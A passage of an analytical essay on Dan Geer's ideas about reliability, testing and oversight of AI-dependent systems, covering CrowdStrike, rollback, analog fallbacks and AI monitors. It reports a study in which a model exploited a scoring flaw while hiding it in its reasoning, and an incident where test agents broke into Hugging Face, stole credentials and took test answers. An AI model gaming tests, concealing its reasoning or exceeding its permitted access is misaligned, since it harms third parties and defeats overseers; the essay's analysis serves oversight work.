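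Randomness makes testing slower but not impossible. Suppose a model makes a dangerous mistake once in a thousand uses. A tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and about 3,000 more without a mistake to be reasonably confident that a repair has made it rarer. Meanwhile, a service handling ten million requests a day would make the mistake ten thousand times a day. Geer confused random variation with updating when he suggested that users of generative AI are in effect constantly receiving software updates they don't see. Random outputs are like throws of the same die, whose odds a statistician can work out, whereas an update is more like someone swapping the die overnight.

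Geer's doubt about whether tests can be realistic is harder to answer. He thinks no sample can represent what happens when a product such as ChatGPT reaches the whole world, so developers can really test it only in live use. This makes it hard to follow his own rule that people should verify a system before they depend on it. Developers can reduce the problem by releasing a system to a few people first, though some failures may appear only at full scale.

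### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Modern AI models readily explain their actions when asked, and many write out a chain of reasoning before they act. Experiments can test whether these words describe what produced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 percent.

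The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a scoring flaw that rewarded wrong answers. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases, but on most of the tasks it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time. Geer had compared this kind of training to B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which the experimenter rewards behaviour and ignores the mind behind it. Rewarding only the answer does not specifically train a model to report accurately how it got there.

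Written reasoning can still be useful to someone who reads a lot of it. If a model reveals an improper shortcut a quarter of the time, and each use is independent, a reviewer who checks ten uses has a 94 percent chance of catching it at least once. If the model reveals it only 2 percent of the time, the chance falls to 18 percent, and it may be lower because a model that omits one kind of shortcut may omit it every time. The results come from early reasoning models. They show omission, which is not the same as lying, so they support Geer's advice to distrust a system's account of itself more than they support his assumption that algorithms will learn to deceive.

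The alternative is to look inside the system, and Geer may be too pessimistic about that. A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, each computing a number from the numbers it receives. The standard view is that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so we learn little from knowing when it is active.

If most neurons turned out to have one main job, efficiency would have mixed jobs together within neurons less than researchers thought, and Geer's link between efficiency and opacity would be weaker still. But knowing each neuron's job would not meet Geer's standard, because he asks for the reason behind a particular decision, on demand. A directory of what every employee in a company does would not explain why the company closed a factory. Similarly, explaining a network's decision requires somebody to trace how thousands of neurons acted together.

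### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Swarztrauber told Tews in August that the models broke in and took the answers to the test because they had worked out that Hugging Face probably had them.

Investigators can establish what the agents did more easily than why. Swarztrauber describes thousands of actions and stolen credentials, and investigators can look for traces of both in the logs of the computers involved.

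Why the agents did this is less certain, because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. They may, for example, have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test as well as to take the answers. A developer who thinks they were only after the answers will guard the answers, which may do little to stop agents that are trying to find out how they are graded.

An explanation pieced together after a break-in would come too late for Geer's rule, which requires a system to give reasons on demand and before anyone depends on it. Swarztrauber thought it might have made a difference if the agents had had to stop and ask a human whether they were allowed to hack Hugging Face. That person would have needed to see what the agents were about to do and be able to refuse, but not to understand their motives. Hugging Face's own security team used AI to analyse the attack. The American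 model they tried refused to help because of its safety restrictions, so they used a Chinese one.

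## What Geer would require of systems that depend on AI

Geer does not expect engineers to build complex systems that never fail. *It Is Time to Act* describes two ways to reach total reliability, driving the mean time between failures to infinity or the mean time to repair to zero. The two are arithmetically equivalent. A system that fails every 1,000 hours and takes ten hours to repair is down about 1 percent of the time, and engineers can cut that to about 0.1 percent by making failures ten times rarer or repairs ten times faster.

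For some kinds of harm, repairing a failure quickly is not equivalent to preventing it. Restoring a server in a second ends an outage but does not bring back stolen records. Repair time also includes the time it takes to notice the failure, which is why Geer calls "no silent failure" the highest goal of security engineering.

### Whether flaws are sparse or dense

Geer's choice between the two routes depends on how many flaws software contains. If flaws are sparse, he told The Cipher Brief, finding and fixing them is worth the money, as long as developers do not add new ones faster. If flaws are dense, the search wastes money and misleads people about whether they are getting safer. If nobody knows which is true, he would aim for instant recovery.

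Suppose an attacker has a 1 percent chance of finding any particular flaw in a year. With six flaws in a program, the chance that he finds at least one is 5.9 percent, and fixing one flaw lowers it to 4.9 percent. With 6,000 flaws, he is practically certain to find one even after the developers have fixed 3,000, so they could report thousands of repairs without having made the program safer.

In June 2025, Aitel and Geer saw many obstacles to language models matching even an average person at finding bugs by reading code. Less than a year later, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* rated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers. The model had found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In total, Mozilla fixed 423 in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes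 Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026).

Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders could at last find them all, but a finite number can still be as large as 6,000. The number found also depends heavily on who or what is searching. An earlier Claude model had led to only 22 security fixes two versions before, and a better model may find more.

Anthropic (2026) gives figures for a wider range of software, based on using its models to search open-source projects. By 2 November 2026, these searches had flagged 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2 percent to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, often without outside review, and knew of 629 repairs. Openwall (2026) reproduced figures from May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 and knew of 97 repairs. The number of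 reported flaws without a known repair had therefore nearly tripled in less than six months, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about how few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic would not release details. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the time patches take. Maintainers may also not consider every flaw worth treating as a vulnerability, since the reviewers' count includes real bugs that a maintainer may decide not to fix.

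The experience of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion installations, supports the second explanation. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) describes a scan that reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he writes that an Anthropic service reported 45 more in November, and the team accepted five, all of low severity. However, the project is still finding vulnerabilities. It confirmed 81 from all sources in about the first ten months of 2026, while in its whole history up to May it had published 188.

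Whether flaws are sparse seems to depend on the program and on how serious a flaw must be to count. Serious flaws may already be sparse in curl, which has had decades of scrutiny. Across open-source software, AI is finding flaws faster than people are fixing them, and the total remains unknown. Geer recommends fast recovery for that situation.

Aitel and Geer acknowledge that the question may become moot if AI tools eliminate whole classes of flaws. Memory errors are one such class, and Stenberg estimates that a programming language that prevents them would have avoided 14 of the 81 curl vulnerabilities.

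### Recovery with nobody in the loop

In *A Rubicon*, Geer wrote that instant recovery "may be circular", because it requires automation with no people in the loop, "meaning runaway trains". When he later recommended instant recovery to The Cipher Brief, he did not mention this risk. *A Rubicon* also lists a third strategy, to stop deploying new technology until engineers have found and removed the risks already in place. Microsoft did something like this in the early 2000s, at a cost of more than $100 million. Geer thought a general pause would be the easiest strategy technically and the hardest politically.

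The two positions are compatible if automatic recovery does only what people have chosen and tested beforehand. When a computer restores yesterday's version after a crash, nobody has to make a judgement at that moment, because engineers have already decided which version to keep. This fits Geer's demand after the CrowdStrike outage for "pre-built, testable mitigations".

They are harder to reconcile if the system has to work out a new repair for itself. Aitel and Geer want infrastructure that assesses newly found flaws instantly and automates defences that used to move at human pace. An AI that writes and installs its own patches within seconds would be the runaway train of the 2018 essay. Geer's other measures would limit the damage from a bad patch, but the patch would still have been installed without human approval.

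### Staged release and rollback

The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 shows what happens without these measures. According to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the company sent out ten to twelve updates a day that specified which threats its software should look for. One update contained an input for which the software had no rule, and the company's checks missed the mismatch. The software runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer rather than just one program.

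The CrowdStrike outage took down about 8.5 million Windows devices, and one insurer estimated the losses at $5.4 billion. Schneier on Security's *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness* reports that airlines cancelled nearly 7,000 flights. Many machines could not restart properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike introduced an automated method on 22 July, three days after the failure, and about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

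CrowdStrike had sent the update to every customer at once. It released its program code in stages but did not consider these threat updates to be code. Geer's model for a safer release is the clinical trial, in which researchers give a drug to one group, compare that group with another, and stop early if the difference is alarming. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the affected machines, it would have crashed about 85,000 and could have stopped there. It now sends threat updates to its own computers first, then to customers who volunteer, then to everyone else.

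Staging delays updates, and Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told the House Committee on Homeland Security that customers who wait go without the latest information about threats. Staging also works best for faults that show up quickly. A fault that appears only on the last day of the year would go unnoticed through every stage of a release in July. Drug researchers can follow their patients for a year, but a company that issues ten updates a day cannot wait that long for each.

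Geer also told The Cipher Brief that anyone who uses automatic updates needs automatic rollback "at the very least". With rollback, the computer keeps the last version that worked and returns to it if the new one fails. The part that does this has to start before the part that might fail, or it will crash too. These safeguards existed before 2024. Symantec, another security company, built automatic rollback and began to release updates gradually after one of its updates crashed customers' computers in 2007.

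Rollback can itself be dangerous, because the old version may contain the flaw that the update was meant to repair. An attacker who can trigger a rollback can then reintroduce that flaw. If an AI agent makes payments, its developer can restore last week's model but cannot recall the payments made since, so a bank would need to hold them for a while before they became final.

Automatic updates can themselves give attackers access to a system. Geer's example is NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017 through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. He therefore thinks some organizations, especially obvious targets, should test updates on an internal system first or not accept them automatically.

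### Stress tests and reduced operation

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators asked banks whether they would remain solvent if unemployment rose and house prices fell at the same time. Geer wants similar tests for digital systems. He asks whether a major supplier could still operate if a third of all network bandwidth disappeared and half of all desktop computers needed reinstalling by hand.

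The failures have to be simultaneous because each can make the others worse, and separate tests would miss that effect. A company with 10,000 desktops might have twenty technicians, each of whom can reinstall ten a day. They would need 25 days to reinstall half the desktops. But if they download the software over the network, and the download is what takes the time, losing a third of the bandwidth would stretch the work to more than 37 days.

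A test on paper covers only the connections its planners know about, and by Geer's own account the dangerous ones are hidden. A company would learn more by disconnecting a supplier for an afternoon, though it would lose some business.

To pass such a test, a system usually has to be able to run in a reduced mode. A hospital might treat only emergencies, and a bank whose AI fraud filter has failed might go back to a few simple rules and refuse large transfers. Somebody has to design that mode in advance. Geer recalls a lecturer's rule of thumb from his student days that 40 percent of a program's code should deal with errors. He isn't sure he understood the lecturer correctly, but he takes the rule as a sign that "efficiency is not everything".

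### A second AI to watch the first

Geer asked The Cipher Brief whether generative AI, because it behaves unpredictably, needs a second AI to monitor it. He also asked whether the second AI would use half as much power again, twice as much or ten times as much, but he gave no estimate.

How much computation the watcher adds depends on its size and what it does. If it is a tenth of the size of the first model and processes the same amount of text, it adds roughly a tenth. If it is the same size and redoes the whole task to compare answers, it doubles the computation. A company could also have the small model read everything and a large one redo the most suspicious 5 percent, which would add about 15 percent in total.

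Power may be a smaller problem than shared blind spots. Suppose that an AI monitor misses 5 percent of faults, and a company adds a second check. These invented figures show how many of 10,000 faults would get past both:

| Second check | Share of the first monitor's misses that it also misses | Faults that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| AI monitor with independent errors | 5% | 25 |
| AI monitor with similar errors | 60% | 300 |
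| Simple rule with unrelated errors | 30% | 150 |

Each AI monitor in the table misses 5 percent of faults overall. Together they miss 0.25 percent if their errors are independent, but 3 percent if the second misses 60 percent of what the first misses. Even a crude rule, such as a limit on payment size, works better as a second check than the similar AI because it fails for different reasons. This applies Geer's case for diverse mechanisms to oversight.

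Language models make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The 60 percent in the table is a different quantity, the chance that the second monitor errs at all on a fault the first has missed. The researchers also found that more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying the two best monitors from two suppliers may give less protection than it seems to.

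### Why the fallback has to stay in use

The central proposal of *A Rubicon* is an "accessible, continuously exercised analog option", a manual or disconnected way of doing whatever society now does digitally. Geer compares it to theatre exits, which have to be numerous enough and tested before there is a fire. A fallback that is stored unused decays because equipment rusts, suppliers close, and the people who knew how to use it retire.

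In December 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Workers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. They had this fallback because the grid still had manual switches and they still knew how to use them.

In 2017 Senator Angus King of Maine introduced S.79, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act, which concerned disconnected and analog controls for the power grid. Geer called it "precisely the kind of step that must be taken". Congress enacted a version in December 2019 as part of the annual defence authorization act. The law set up a pilot programme for national laboratories to study weaknesses in the grid and test ways to isolate critical equipment, but it didn't require utilities to install anything, so it fell well short of what Geer wanted.

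Geer would keep fallbacks in use by giving citizens a right to opt out of digital services. Shops and offices would then have to keep other ways of serving people, which everyone could use in an emergency. His one example is cash. When he wrote, Massachusetts was the only state that required merchants to accept it. Others, including New Jersey and Colorado, have since passed similar laws.

Cash also shows a limit of the idea, because the minority who opt out can keep a skill alive without keeping enough capacity for everyone else. If one purchase in ten is in cash, shops will have tills and staff who can make change, but not enough notes for the other nine when the card network fails. Cash machines depend on computers too, so the fallback lasts only as long as the money already in people's wallets and tills.

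Geer overstates the link between security and the freedom to opt out when he says, "You get both or you get neither." An airline can require its pilots to land by hand several times every six months without giving passengers any choice. Drills like these can keep a fallback in use, as the right to opt out can, though there are other arguments for that right.

### Cost, latecomers and automated attackers

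Fallbacks cost money even in years when nobody needs them. Geer replies that society has already paid for the analog systems that still exist, and that rebuilding them later would be unaffordable. But the money already spent covers only construction, not upkeep or training. Suppose a hospital group spends $1 million a year to keep paper procedures usable, and those procedures would cut the loss from a major outage from $50 million to $10 million. They pay for themselves if such an outage happens more than once in forty years. Nobody can estimate that frequency well. Geer would fund the procedures because of that uncertainty, though a finance director would cite it as grounds to refuse.

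Insurance, the obvious alternative, may not cover the largest failures. Geer quotes the reinsurer Munich Re, which said it would rather leave the cyber business than insure cyber war, because the industry might not survive the losses. A company that pays for a fallback may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Geer concedes that neither route to reliability improves profits, so he wants regulation to require reliability.

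Countries that went straight to digital systems have no old ones to preserve. Geer says they will "never" have the protection that older infrastructure gives, and he offers them no remedy. But such a country can print cash, stock paper forms and put manual switches in new substations. It would have to pay for these from the start and train people who have never worked that way.

Fully automated attackers are a more serious objection, since people working by hand cannot keep up with them. Geer's best reply is that a fallback does not have to be fast if the attacker can't reach it, and no program can turn a valve that has no motor and no network connection. This reply works for a water supply that a few workers can run for a week, but not for a payment system that handles thousands of transactions a second, where a slow substitute would leave most people unable to pay even if it were perfectly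 safe.

AI may also change the software that these measures are meant to protect. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier imagines people asking an AI for a program, using it once and deleting it. Staged release and rollback would make little sense for such a program, because it has no other users and no earlier version. A flaw in it would normally harm only one person. But if the same AI wrote everybody's programs, it might put the same flaw in millions of them, and the AI's developer would need to release the AI itself in stages and be able to roll it back.
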